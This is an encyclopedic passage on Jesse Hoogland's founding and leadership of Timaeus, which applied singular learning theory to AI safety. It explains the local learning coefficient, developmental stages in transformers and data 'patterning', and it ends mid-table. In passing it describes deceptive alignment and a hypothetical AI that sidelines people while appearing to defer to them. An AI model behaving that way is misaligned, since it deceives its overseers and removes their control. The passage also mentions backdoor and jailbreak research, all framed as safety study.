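# Jesse Hoogland's founding and leadership of Timaeus, 2023 to 2026

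## How Timaeus began and the theory behind it

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that applied singular learning theory (SLT), a branch of mathematical statistics, to AI safety. Jesse Hoogland co-founded it in 2023 and ran it as executive director. In 2026 it merged with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to form Resolution, a larger nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

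Hoogland took a master's degree in theoretical physics at the University of Amsterdam and co-founded a health-technology startup before going "all in on AI safety", as Timaeus put it when it launched. He then spent two successive rounds in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors, where he was mentored by Evan Hubinger. He also worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's AI safety lab at the University of Cambridge.

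While in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, Hoogland wrote a long introduction to SLT titled *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. The people he thanked for comments included Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London. Within a year the three were starting an organisation around the theory.

### Singular learning theory

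A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss landscape is the surface you get if each possible setting of the parameters is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground at that point. Training moves the network downhill on this surface.

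Much of classical statistics assumes that models are "regular", meaning that no two parameter settings give the same behaviour and the loss curves upward in every direction from its lowest point, like a bowl. Neural networks break both assumptions. If the weight that carries a unit's output onward is zero, for example, the weights feeding into that unit can take any value without changing the network's behaviour. Several non-zero weights can also cancel one another out. The settings with the lowest loss then form a valley floor. Where parts of this floor cross or pinch together, there are singularities, points at which the floor has no well-defined tangent.

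Sumio Watanabe, a Japanese mathematician, developed the statistics of such models with his students over about two decades, Murfet told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (episode 31, 2024). Watanabe's main tool was the resolution of singularities, a technique from algebraic geometry that redraws an awkward shape in new coordinates that make its crossings simple enough to calculate with.

The quantity that Timaeus used most is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted from a global measure of Watanabe's. Take a low point in the landscape and a small error tolerance ε. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at that point. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks too, and in the simplest case it does so as a power of ε:

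V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. (In other cases a logarithmic factor appears alongside the power.)

A model with one parameter, w, illustrates this. If the loss is w², the values of w with a loss below 0.0001 run from −0.01 to 0.01, so their volume, which in one dimension is a length, is 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, they run from −0.1 to 0.1, and the volume is 0.2, ten times as much. With the tolerance lowered from 0.0001 to 0.00000001, the volumes are 0.0002 and 0.02, a hundredfold difference. For a tolerance of ε, the volumes are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). The LLC is the exponent, so it is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

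A low LLC thus means a roomy minimum, and SLT counts a solution there as simple because it takes little precision to specify. Lau and colleagues explain that each halving of the tolerance takes λ extra bits. In a regular model with d parameters, λ is always d/2, so counting parameters is a fair way to measure complexity, but this isn't true of singular models. Lau and colleagues compare two landscapes with two parameters each. The bowl w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1, while w₁²w₂⁴, whose minima form two crossing lines, has an LLC of 1/4.

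Nobody can calculate these volumes directly for a large network, so Lau and colleagues built an estimator. They move the parameters away from the trained setting, using training steps with added noise and a pull back towards the start, and record how far the average loss rises. Multiplying that rise by n / log n, where n is the number of training examples, gives the estimate. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These are simplified networks for which the true answer is known from theory. On an image classifier, they found that higher learning rates and smaller batches of data led to lower LLCs and better accuracy on new images, even where nearly all the training losses had fallen to zero.

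*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which proposes a different measure of local volume, argues that the LLC estimator's pull back to the starting point is ad hoc and that its sampling takes many passes through the data. Researchers still use the LLC, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of interpretability, presents it as a measure of a network's effective local complexity.

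### How more data can change the answer

The LLC bears on learning through a second formula. A Bayesian learner does not pick one parameter setting. It gives every setting a probability in the light of the data, and the distribution of these probabilities is the posterior. How much of the posterior lies in a given region of the landscape depends on the region's free energy, F. The lower the free energy, the larger the share, and the share falls off exponentially as F rises. Watanabe showed that for large n, leaving out smaller terms,

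F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the loss at the region's best point, λ is the LLC there and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalises error and the second penalises complexity.

The second term comes from the volume scaling above. With n examples, a setting keeps an appreciable probability only if its loss is within roughly 1/n of the best. The volume of such settings is about (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n.

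Error counts in proportion to n, complexity only in proportion to log n. With little data, therefore, a crude and simple solution can hold most of the posterior, and with enough data it must give way to a more accurate one. Take a simple solution with a loss of 0.101 and an LLC of 20, and a complex solution with a loss of 0.100 and an LLC of 30:

| Training examples (n) | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution |
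|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,194 | 1,276 |
| 117,000 | 12,050 | 12,050 |
| 1,000,000 | 101,276 | 100,414 |

The two solutions are equally probable when n / log n equals the LLC gap divided by the loss gap, here 10 / 0.001 = 10,000, or n near 117,000 examples. Because probability depends exponentially on free energy, the change is abrupt. At 111,000 examples the simple solution is still about 175 times as probable as the complex one, but by 122,000 the complex one is about 130 times as probable as the simple one.

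A "phase transition" in SLT is this switch of the posterior from one region to another. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, observed one in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network must compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them, and its good solutions arrange the features as the corners of regular polygons. A pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.069 and an LLC of 7. A hexagon has a loss of 0.048 and an LLC of 8.5. Chen and colleagues calculated that the posterior should move from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples, and when they sampled from it, they found the change between 600 and 700.

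The match is good, but it relied on one of the smaller terms. The two-term formula alone would put the switch near 445, so it is only a rough guide at such small sample sizes.

People who train neural networks also use "phase transition" to mean a sudden drop in the loss after a plateau. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that such a drop during training matches a switch in the posterior. Chen and colleagues, for instance, never saw ordinary training jump from the pentagon to the hexagon. The underlying difficulty is that engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, a step-by-step search for lower loss. Hoogland had said in his MATS introduction that he was not convinced this amounts to Bayesian inference, and he called the gap his "overall biggest source of doubt" about the theory. Timaeus first set out to test how far training does proceed by phase transitions.

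### From Murfet's plan to Hoogland's organisation

The idea of using SLT for alignment came from Murfet, an algebraic geometer. In *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Hoogland, he said he came to the subject through Watanabe's work, curious about why a deep part of his own field was central to Bayesian statistics. He was not yet thinking about AI safety. With the statistician Susan Wei and others at Melbourne, he made the case for the theory as pure science. In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), Murfet, Wei and colleagues argued that some standard approximations are wrong for neural networks because the networks are singular, and remarked that SLT had made few inroads into the theory of deep learning.

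Murfet became interested in alignment some years later. He had founded metauni, an online learning community that held hundreds of seminars, some of them on AI alignment, and his "SLT for Alignment Plan" grew out of these. The plan sketched connections between SLT and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a trained network do. In its 2023 funding proposal on Manifund, a platform where donors back individual projects, the team credited Murfet with the plan, and Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel with first explaining to alignment researchers what SLT might offer them. The two had done so in a sequence of posts on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the alignment community publishes.

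The team also ran a conference in the summer of 2023 to bring together SLT specialists and alignment researchers, few of whom had encountered SLT a year earlier. *Singularities against the Singularity*, the post that announced it, listed a week online from 19 to 23 June and then a meeting in Berkeley, California, from 24 June to 2 July. The first week consisted of tutorials, which the Topos Institute (2023) streamed, and the second of research talks. About 140 people took part online and 40 in person, and the organisers recorded more than 30 hours of lectures.

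The summit also produced a research programme, developmental interpretability. Hoogland (2023) defined it in *Developmental Interpretability* as an agenda that "studies how structure forms in neural networks", with the practical aim of building tools to detect, locate, interpret and prevent the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities. On 12 July, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and Stan van Wingerden (2023) laid out the full plan in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*.

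Hoogland later explained the reasoning on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. A trained network may have hundreds of billions of parameters, too many to study one at a time. If the network formed through a limited number of distinct changes during training, a researcher could study those changes instead. There are also too many training steps to study individually, but SLT offered a larger unit, the phase transition, which Hoogland compared to a developmental stage in biology.

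Watanabe has since written about the connection himself, in a section on alignment in his *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics and Machine Learning Theory* (2024). He points out that parameters in a singular model have no uniquely determined role, so inspecting them cannot settle whether the model has learned what its designer intended. He lists phase transitions during learning as a further problem.

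Planning for Timaeus began in June 2023, the month of the summit, and the founders announced it on 22 October, with a first grant of $142,000. Hoogland was executive director. Van Wingerden, who had also studied theoretical physics in Amsterdam and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm, ran operations and finances. Gietelink Oldenziel was in charge of strategy and outreach. Hubinger, who had mentored Hoogland, and the alignment researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple became advisers.

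Murfet's formal position is less clear, because two versions of Timaeus's announcement describe it differently. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, he heads the core team as research director. The LessWrong version leaves him off the team list and describes him as having established the research agenda to which Timaeus was contributing. Either way, he kept his post at Melbourne.

The name comes from a dialogue by Plato, in which the character Timaeus matches the elements to the regular solids, such as the cube and the icosahedron. The founders conceded that Plato's theory is wrong, but they liked the conviction behind it that mathematics can explain the natural world. They hoped it could explain neural networks too.

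Hoogland credited Murfet with the agenda, calling him "the one who really put forth this agenda" in AXRP's episode 38.2, recorded in late 2024. Murfet wrote in the comments under the launch post that he had plenty of experience running an academic research group but that building a scientific institution was "a next-level problem", and he asked readers for advice. Much of the work of building the institution went to Hoogland. In the AXRP interview, he described his job as running experiments on many small models, giving a great many talks, organising workshops, and approaching individual researchers whose questions he thought SLT might help answer.

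## Hoogland's case for an organisation devoted to this theory

Hoogland's case starts from the fact that developers shape an AI system's behaviour mostly by choosing what to train it on. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, Hoogland (2025) identified an ordinary deep learning technique behind each of the main alignment methods. Training a model to predict the next word of internet text gives it general abilities, and safety fine-tuning applies the same procedure to examples of helpful and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, improves its reasoning when the rewards come from automatic checks of its maths and code, and aligns it when they reflect human preferences.

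An audience member asked why data should matter more than computing power or network design. Hoogland replied that the same design produces completely different models when trained on different data, and that different designs often develop very similar internal representations when trained on the same data.

Nobody can yet predict how data turns into structure inside a model, or how that structure will behave in new situations. Two networks can reach the same loss in different ways, or behave identically throughout training and then diverge in use. The case that most worries alignment researchers is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and pursues other aims afterwards.

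The position paper *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) concluded that tests of behaviour cannot give enough assurance about widely used, generally capable systems. It used SLT to show how training might go wrong even if the data specify exactly the right behaviour. The intended behaviour might have the lowest loss but be complicated, because human values are full of exceptions, while a crude rule of thumb might be slightly less accurate but much simpler. By the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner with too few examples would then mostly favour the crude rule.

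In theory, enough data would fix this, but it's unclear how much a large model would need, or how closely ordinary training follows the Bayesian rule. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues treated the link between training and the Bayesian rule as a hypothesis, supported by an experiment in which small networks approached a simpler solution before settling on a more accurate one. They also warned that real-world data contain patterns nobody would want a model to act on. For instance, an AI system might learn that people make comparatively poor decisions, and sideline them while appearing to defer to them.

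### Four linked structures

The proposed remedy was to trace the influence of data through four kinds of structure. In its report on 2024, Timaeus called the links between these structures the "S4 correspondence".

| Structure | What it consists of | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Statistical patterns in the examples | The developers' choice of data |
| Loss landscape | The shape and singularities of the loss | The data and the network's design |
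| Learning dynamics | The path that training takes | The landscape and the training method |
| Internal algorithms | The mechanisms in the finished model | The learning process |

Timaeus described interpretability as "reading" a model and alignment as "writing" one. To read a model, a researcher would work back from the landscape to the algorithms. This relies on the hypothesis, which Hoogland called structural Bayesianism, that the landscape's geometry around a trained network reflects the algorithms the network has learned. He thought these algorithms might be easier to find in the geometry than in the weights.

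The method resembles tapping a piece of metal and listening to the sound. A researcher shifts the data slightly, for example by adding a small proportion h of extra computer code, and tracks some property φ of the model, averaged over parameter settings close to the trained one. For small h,

φ(h) ≈ φ(0) + χh

where χ, the susceptibility, is the rate at which the property responds. If φ is the loss associated with one component of the network, a large χ links that component to that kind of data.

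The formula holds only for small shifts, but many of the feared failures involve large ones. Hoogland suggested adding higher-order terms. He noted that physicists seldom need to go far beyond second-order terms, and said "maybe we're lucky like that here."

Writing, which Timaeus called "patterning", would go in the other direction, from the behaviour a developer wants to the data that would produce it. Hoogland compared it to condensed matter physics, in which researchers can sometimes start with the properties they want in a material and work out a recipe. This was the more distant goal, and in early 2025 Timaeus expected its theory to inform new alignment techniques over two years or more.

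Reinforcement learning makes both tasks harder, because a model's actions affect the data it learns from next. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accepted that any adequate theory would have to cover this, and they expected reinforcement learning to be a key part of training the next generation of models. It is therefore a large omission from Hoogland's talk.

### The steam engine comparison

Hoogland used an episode from the Industrial Revolution to answer the argument that developers built today's models with very little theory, so perhaps they could align them without much theory too. In 1817 a boiler exploded on a steam packet in Norwich, killing ten people. Engineers had been improving steam engines by trial and error and had reached pressures that nobody understood well. A parliamentary committee recommended replacing cast iron with wrought iron, fitting safety valves and running pressure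 tests. Hoogland compared these measures to more interpretable designs, guardrails and tests for dangerous capabilities, respectively.

In his account, the committee also asked for long-term research into what would happen as pressures and temperatures kept rising. Much of the answer came from thermodynamics, by his estimate two to five decades later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues made the same comparison and added one with nuclear power stations, which they said could not run safely without a deep understanding of the physics.

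The history is good evidence that trial and error can stop being enough as a technology develops. Its timing supports Hoogland's case less well, because the practical remedies came first and the theory took decades. By early 2025, Timaeus itself was warning that AI progress was accelerating.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conceded that it was "quite plausible" that nobody can understand neural networks as well as safety requires. But they argued that simple techniques had already found rich structure in large language models, and that the interior of the stars had once seemed just as inaccessible.

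### Why the theory needed an organisation

Murfet already had a research group in Melbourne, so Timaeus needed a justification beyond the case for SLT. At the launch, the founders promised a "full stack" approach, from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. In Filan's interview *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland said that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus applied the tools and tried to get them working on the most advanced models as quickly as possible.

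The founders also thought that AI safety had too few senior researchers and mentors, and that the problem was too urgent to wait for the young people in the field to gain experience. They hoped to bring in established scientists, and SLT gave mathematicians and physicists a way to contribute with skills they already had. The team's 2023 conference in Oxford drew academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan, and a two-day programme followed it to introduce senior researchers to long-term open problems. In its first progress report, in February 2024, Timaeus said that its own bottleneck was a lack of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects.

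Hoogland told Filan that he also wanted outreach to make people familiar enough with the work that Timaeus could one day hand its techniques to AI laboratories and policymakers. By the first progress report, the team had given talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had released a software package with introductory notebooks so that others could use its methods.

The team made its boldest argument in the 2023 Manifund proposal, writing, "This agenda and its impact would not exist without us." That is fair as a claim about the people, since the proposal counted Murfet as part of the core team and the idea of using SLT for alignment was his. It is less convincing as a case for what a new organisation would add, because Murfet's group and its collaborators had mostly or entirely completed two of the four papers in the first progress report before Timaeus launched. Studying how structure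 forms during training was not new either. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that Naomi Saphra had proposed much the same in an earlier post, though without SLT.

### Doubts about the theory

The researcher Joar Skalse, who had attended the SLT workshop in June 2023, made one of the most detailed criticisms in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). Skalse denied that SLT explains why neural networks generalise, that is, do well on examples they have not seen. A network with 500,000 parameters can learn to recognise handwritten digits from 50,000 images, but a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should by default generalise very badly.

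As Skalse understood SLT's explanation, learners end up in regions with a low learning coefficient, and these regions contain simple functions. He objected that a low learning coefficient doesn't imply simple functions, because it depends on how a model's parameters translate into functions. His counterexample was a model with 15 parameters that produces curves with powers up to x⁴. One parameter sets the constant term, while the coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five. Those five can vary in many ways without changing their product, so Skalse argued that the model would favour complicated curves over simpler ones that fit the data equally well.

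Murfet agreed with much of this. In the discussion below the post, he said that SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than it seems to need can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so. He called the title of Hoogland's MATS introduction, *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, "clickbaity", but had no objection to the text. He thought the theory's value lay, at least for the moment, in understanding phase transitions and the emergence of structure.

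Another commenter replied that the polynomial model has the same redundancy at every parameter setting, whereas in a neural network simpler functions have additional redundancy. Skalse accepted that his example was pathological and that a low coefficient almost certainly goes with simplicity in neural networks. But he said that this depends on facts about neural networks that SLT leaves out, and that given those facts, the theory is no longer needed to explain generalisation.

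Skalse thought that gradient descent was close enough to Bayesian learning in practice, the point Hoogland himself doubted most. In a review of the plan that Hoogland and colleagues had published, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment. But she said that SLT lacked a link between ideal Bayesian inference and practical training, as well as an account of what makes neural networks special.

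In 2025, Hoogland told his audience that SLT "solves" (his quotation marks) the problem of generalisation for Bayesian learners, but only on new data of the same kind as the training data and subject to some technical conditions. This leaves open most of what matters for alignment, which is concerned with how models behave in unfamiliar situations.

Dmitry Vaintrob raised a different problem in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. Watanabe's results become exact as the amount of data goes to infinity, but with finite data the errors could be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. In his exchange with Skalse, Murfet thought only experiments could settle how well the formulas work in practice. The formulas had done better than he expected on small samples in a toy model, but he regarded the question as open for large language models.

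Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, had a more general suspicion of elegant theories. In a 2024 comment on Timaeus' funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, he said he was impressed by how quickly the team had formed and produced research, and gave it some credit for popularising the study of networks throughout training. But he thought earlier attractive approximations had explained little, and gave the neural tangent kernel as an example. This method makes the mathematics of very wide networks manageable by treating a network's output as though it changed linearly with its parameters.

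Gleave therefore wanted stronger evidence than usual, though he noted that he had not examined the research in depth. If SLT proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognise this and move on. He disclosed that he advised the team informally about once a month and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's shared office. Hoogland's approach does at least allow Gleave's doubt to be tested, since it involves checking whether predictions about an ideal Bayesian learner hold for networks trained in the ordinary way.

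### The risk of speeding up AI

A theory that helps people control AI might also help them make it more powerful. In Filan's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet said that he had discussed this risk at length with the Timaeus team and still had no systematic way to weigh it. If AI progress stalled for lack of a deep insight, SLT might provide that insight by helping people design better networks. If developers could reach dangerous capabilities without such an insight, the theory would add little to the danger. Murfet leaned towards the second possibility, because progress in capabilities had so far needed almost no theory, while alignment might well need some. He said he would have to reconsider if capabilities plateaued.

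Hoogland's later argument makes the worry harder to dismiss. He said in 2025 that alignment techniques are capability techniques with different data. If he is right, a reliable method for writing values into a model should also work for writing capabilities. He presented patterning as a way to control both values and capabilities.

The team's 2023 Manifund proposal listed a confidential assessment of capability risks among the project's goals and included a fellowship for that purpose. The team thought the risk was "quite low" for the next year but was less confident about the longer term, and it declined to describe the dangers it had in mind. When Timaeus launched that October, the founders promised to have "institutional forms" for handling the risk in place by the end of their current research sprint.

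When a LessWrong reader asked whether Timaeus would stop publishing by default, the team replied that it did not publish by default and decided project by project. In its 2024 funding proposal, however, Timaeus said it would aim to publish in major conferences and journals unless concerns about capabilities weighed against publishing a particular project. It also promised a risk assessment for each project.

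Timaeus does not appear to have published any outcome of the 2023 assessment. Neither its February 2024 progress report nor Hoogland's August 2026 close-out of the 2024 project mentions one. The assessment was to be confidential, so the team may have carried it out without announcing it.

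## What Timaeus set out to test and what it reported

Timaeus started with two questions that experiments could help answer. The first was whether researchers could measure SLT's quantities, above all the LLC, in networks of realistic size, and whether the theory's predictions held there. The second was whether structure inside networks forms in phase transitions. Developmental interpretability depended on this, because studying a network through its transitions only works if much of the important structure forms during them.

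### The dispute over phase transitions

In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that they thought the strongest criticism of their programme was that, although phase transitions occur in training, nobody knew how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment. A LessWrong reader doubted even that phase transitions occur. Many networks have S-shaped loss curves, with a plateau, a steep drop and another plateau. But in physics, a phase transition involves a change in which state has the lowest energy, and the reader knew of no realistic network where anyone had shown this. S-shaped curves can arise without such a change if several parts of a network are useful only in combination. Each part then improves slowly until the others are partly in place, after which all of them improve quickly.

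The team's reply distinguished two kinds of transition, using terms from Chen and colleagues' toy-model paper. A Bayesian transition is the switch in the posterior that SLT describes, which is a phase transition in the physicist's sense. In a dynamical transition, ordinary training moves from one critical point of the loss, where the gradient is zero, to another. Chen and colleagues proposed that a Bayesian transition underlies each dynamical one, and called this the "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis".

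The team also suggested a way to look for evidence of Bayesian transitions. Suppose training moves from solution A to solution B, which has a lower loss. By the free energy formula, the posterior can have favoured A when data were scarce only if A has the lower LLC. A rise in the LLC as the loss drops is therefore evidence of a Bayesian transition. Chen and colleagues found that drops in the loss came with jumps in the estimated LLC in their toy model. The team conceded that nobody had yet established that Bayesian transitions occur in realistic networks, but it was reasonably confident that they do.

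Another reader thought that detecting transitions would have little use if they happened all the time. The team expected to find the largest ones first and work down to smaller ones as its tools improved. It accepted that the approach might fail if all the transitions that matter for alignment were too small to study without enormous computing power or much more sophisticated ideas.

### The first progress report

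In *Timaeus's First Four Months* (February 2024), Timaeus said it had significantly reduced its uncertainty on both questions. On measurement, it cited the accurate LLC estimates in large deep linear networks. On structure, it cited the transitions in the toy model and newly discovered "hidden" stages in two transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One was a language model with 3 million parameters and the other a regression model with 50,000.

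Two of the four papers behind these claims, the ones on the LLC estimator and the toy model, predated Timaeus. The newer two were Zach Furman and Edmund Lau's paper on estimating the LLC at larger scales and the study of the two transformers. The transformer study was the more important test of the second question, since the toy model is far simpler than any system people use.

### Developmental stages in two transformers

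In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a language model for 50,000 steps on a large collection of text. The model had two layers, each with eight attention heads, which are components that let a model draw on earlier words when it predicts the next one. Other researchers had already studied the inner workings of similar models, so the results could be compared with earlier findings.

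The team estimated the LLC at many points during training, which took about 200 hours on a single high-end graphics processor. They smoothed the resulting curve and looked for plateaus, treating each one as the boundary between two developmental stages. This step used no knowledge of what the model was learning. They then searched for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure that coincided with the stages. (A token is a word or a fragment of one.)

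| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts to use their position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Begins to form heads that look back at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms "induction heads" |
| 17,000 to 50,000 | No significant change found |

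Separate measurements supported these descriptions. Around step 900, for example, the model's predictions came closest to the best possible predictions based on the current token alone. Erasing the model's information about position had almost no effect before that step but made its predictions worse afterwards.

The previous-token heads and induction heads together form an "induction circuit", which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Over the later stages, the model became better at completing the name "Dursley" in the opening of a Harry Potter novel once the name had already appeared.

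The regression model had to infer a linear rule from noisy examples and use it to predict the next answer. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to answer zero, the best guess without using the examples. By step 40,000 it had learned to use them. From then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while its LLC fell steeply. This kind of change matters for safety because the model became less reliable in unfamiliar conditions while its ordinary test results improved.

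Hoogland and colleagues repeated both experiments with five different random seeds. The first four language stages appeared every time, although the last stage split further in three of the five runs. The regression stages were the same in all five. Standard measures of the landscape's curvature detected only one of the four boundaries in the regression model.

The method had weaknesses. The exact boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how flat a plateau has to be. The theory defines the LLC only at a low point in the landscape, which a network has usually not reached in the middle of training. The estimates were stable anyway, but Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why. They had also shown only that changes in the LLC coincide with changes in the model, and they called for further work on whether one causes the other. The 2025 journal version dropped "Drives"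 from the title.

### Why "phase transitions" became "developmental stages"

The stages were gradual. The one in which the induction heads formed lasted 8,500 steps, about a sixth of the training run. Timaeus therefore borrowed the term "developmental stages" from developmental biology, though it still described the changes as consistent with Bayesian phase transitions.

For some stages, this is hard to reconcile with the test the team had proposed under the announcement. The language model's LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, and the regression model's fell for most of its training. If a later solution has both a lower loss and a lower LLC, the two-term formula gives it the lower free energy for any amount of data, so the posterior would not switch from one solution to the other as data increased. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that current theories of network development do not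 explain these stages and called a full explanation an open problem.

The reader's objection therefore still applied to realistic networks. The study supported a weaker claim, that the LLC can reveal changes in a model that are hard to see in the loss. Timaeus no longer predicted that all structure would form in stages the theory could define, but it expected that enough structure would for developmental interpretability to be viable.

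A later experiment fits the theory better. The February 2025 report *Timaeus in 2024* describes regression transformers that had a fixed set of rules to learn. The models memorised the rules when there were few and learned a general method when there were many. At intermediate numbers, they learned the general method first and then switched to memorising, which was more accurate on the training data. The LLC of the memorising solution grew with the number of rules until that solution became too complex for the models to learn. This is the trade-off between error and complexity that the free energy formula describes.

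### Finer measurements and larger models

Hoogland and colleagues expected the LLC of a whole model to show only large changes, such as when the model becomes able to pick up a pattern from the text it is reading (in-context learning). The team therefore developed "refined" versions of the LLC. Hoogland explained to Filan that a researcher can freeze most of the weights and measure the complexity of a single component, or measure the model on different data.

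The team applied both refinements to small language models of the same design. The LLCs of different kinds of attention head followed different curves during training, so the researchers could sort the heads automatically. When they switched to data containing a lot of code, the LLCs of the induction heads rose sharply and diverged. One of these heads specialised in punctuation and other syntax.

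The refined LLC also helped the team find a new circuit, which they called the "multigram circuit". It seems to be necessary for matching nested brackets and quotation marks, where a model must close the inner pair before the outer one. The first clue was that the refined LLC began to fall in the first layer while still rising in the second, as though information were moving between them. The researchers then used established methods, such as disabling individual heads, to confirm that the two layers worked together. Hoogland told Filan that other techniques could probably sort the heads too, and that the team still did not fully understand the model.

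Timaeus made faster progress on working with larger models. In February 2024, it hoped to analyse GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by the end of the year. A year later, it reported that it could estimate the LLC in models with billions of parameters. It did this partly by borrowing methods from ordinary training that adjust the size of each step automatically. The team also found that a few hundred samples often gave consistent results even for large models, though it had feared needing vastly more.

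### A safety goal with a deadline

With its main worries about scale gone, Timaeus aimed to show "concrete safety improvements" in the leading models of the day within six to twelve months, by February 2026 at the latest. It had begun two projects with the UK AI Security Institute and expected to finish both by April 2025. The first, "singular psychometrics", would use SLT to tell whether a model passes a test through memorisation or a more general ability. The second would look for the theoretical limits of compression, which affect how easily a thief could copy a model's weights.

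Timaeus's 2024 funding proposal listed four applied projects. In his August 2026 close-out of the proposal, Hoogland wrote that Timaeus had raised only a fraction of the money it asked for and that its priorities had changed, so it did not try to complete all four.

| Project proposed in 2024 | Outcome by August 2026 |
|---|---|
| A test based on understanding a model's internals as well as its behaviour | Became singular psychometrics, which Timaeus did not publish; some ideas went into a paper on compression |
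| Detecting backdoors, hidden triggers that set off unwanted behaviour | No detector built |
| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | Led to the 2025 position paper, with applied work continuing in a paper on choosing training data |
| Many-shot jailbreaking, which uses a long run of examples to get round a model's safeguards | Not done |

Hoogland did not identify a safety improvement to any frontier model, so on this evidence Timaeus missed its goal. He also did not mention a fifth project, under way in 2024, on how easily further training can undo a model's safety training.

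He said that singular psychometrics had lost much of its value because other researchers had independently taken up some of its main ideas. One was item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. On backdoors, someone outside the project succeeded with the Bayesian influence function, a closely related tool that Hoogland had helped to develop. In place of the jailbreaking project, Baker, Pathak and colleagues (2026) used small transformers trained on artificial sequences to study how to find prompts that bring out a chosen behaviour, in *Elicitation without Backpropagation*.

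The compression paper appeared in October 2025, six months after the date Timaeus had set for its compression project. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, studied quantization, which shrinks a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. A solution with a low LLC has more room around it, so rounding should do less damage. For a model with d parameters, they derived the approximate number of bits needed per weight to keep the rise in loss below ε:

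bits per weight ≈ (λ / d) log₂(1/ε)

They tested the link on Pythia, a family of openly available language models, using checkpoints saved during training from models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the precision a model needed rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC. The fit had an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect, but it left out some checkpoints.

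Nobody knows the true LLC of a large transformer, so this is useful independent evidence that the estimates measure something real. Urdshals and colleagues cautioned that the estimates depend on the sampling method's settings and probably differ from the true values. The models were also smaller than Timaeus had planned. In early 2025, it had said it would reach tens of billions of parameters that year, and possibly hundreds of billions.

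### Choosing data to shape a model

The work on simplicity biases produced the most direct test of Hoogland's hope of "writing" as well as "reading" models. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, a paper accepted by the machine learning conference ICML, worked with a whole table of susceptibilities, χ. Each row stands for a property of the model and each column for a training example. If dh is the change in how heavily each example counts and dμ is the resulting change in the properties, then

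dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change in the properties, a developer runs the equation backwards:

dh = χ† dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest change to the data that should have the desired effect.

In the main experiment, small transformers learned to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. Testing a model on the omitted strings shows which rule it learned, because only a model that counts accepts them.

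Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so SLT predicts that training will favor the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet took 30 existing models, some that counted and some that checked nesting, and measured how individual training examples affected the LLC of each solution. They then made two new datasets by adding more of the examples that set the two rules apart, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

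| Training data | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra strings that are correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets | 0.004 |
| Extra strings in which the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ by two | 0.497 |

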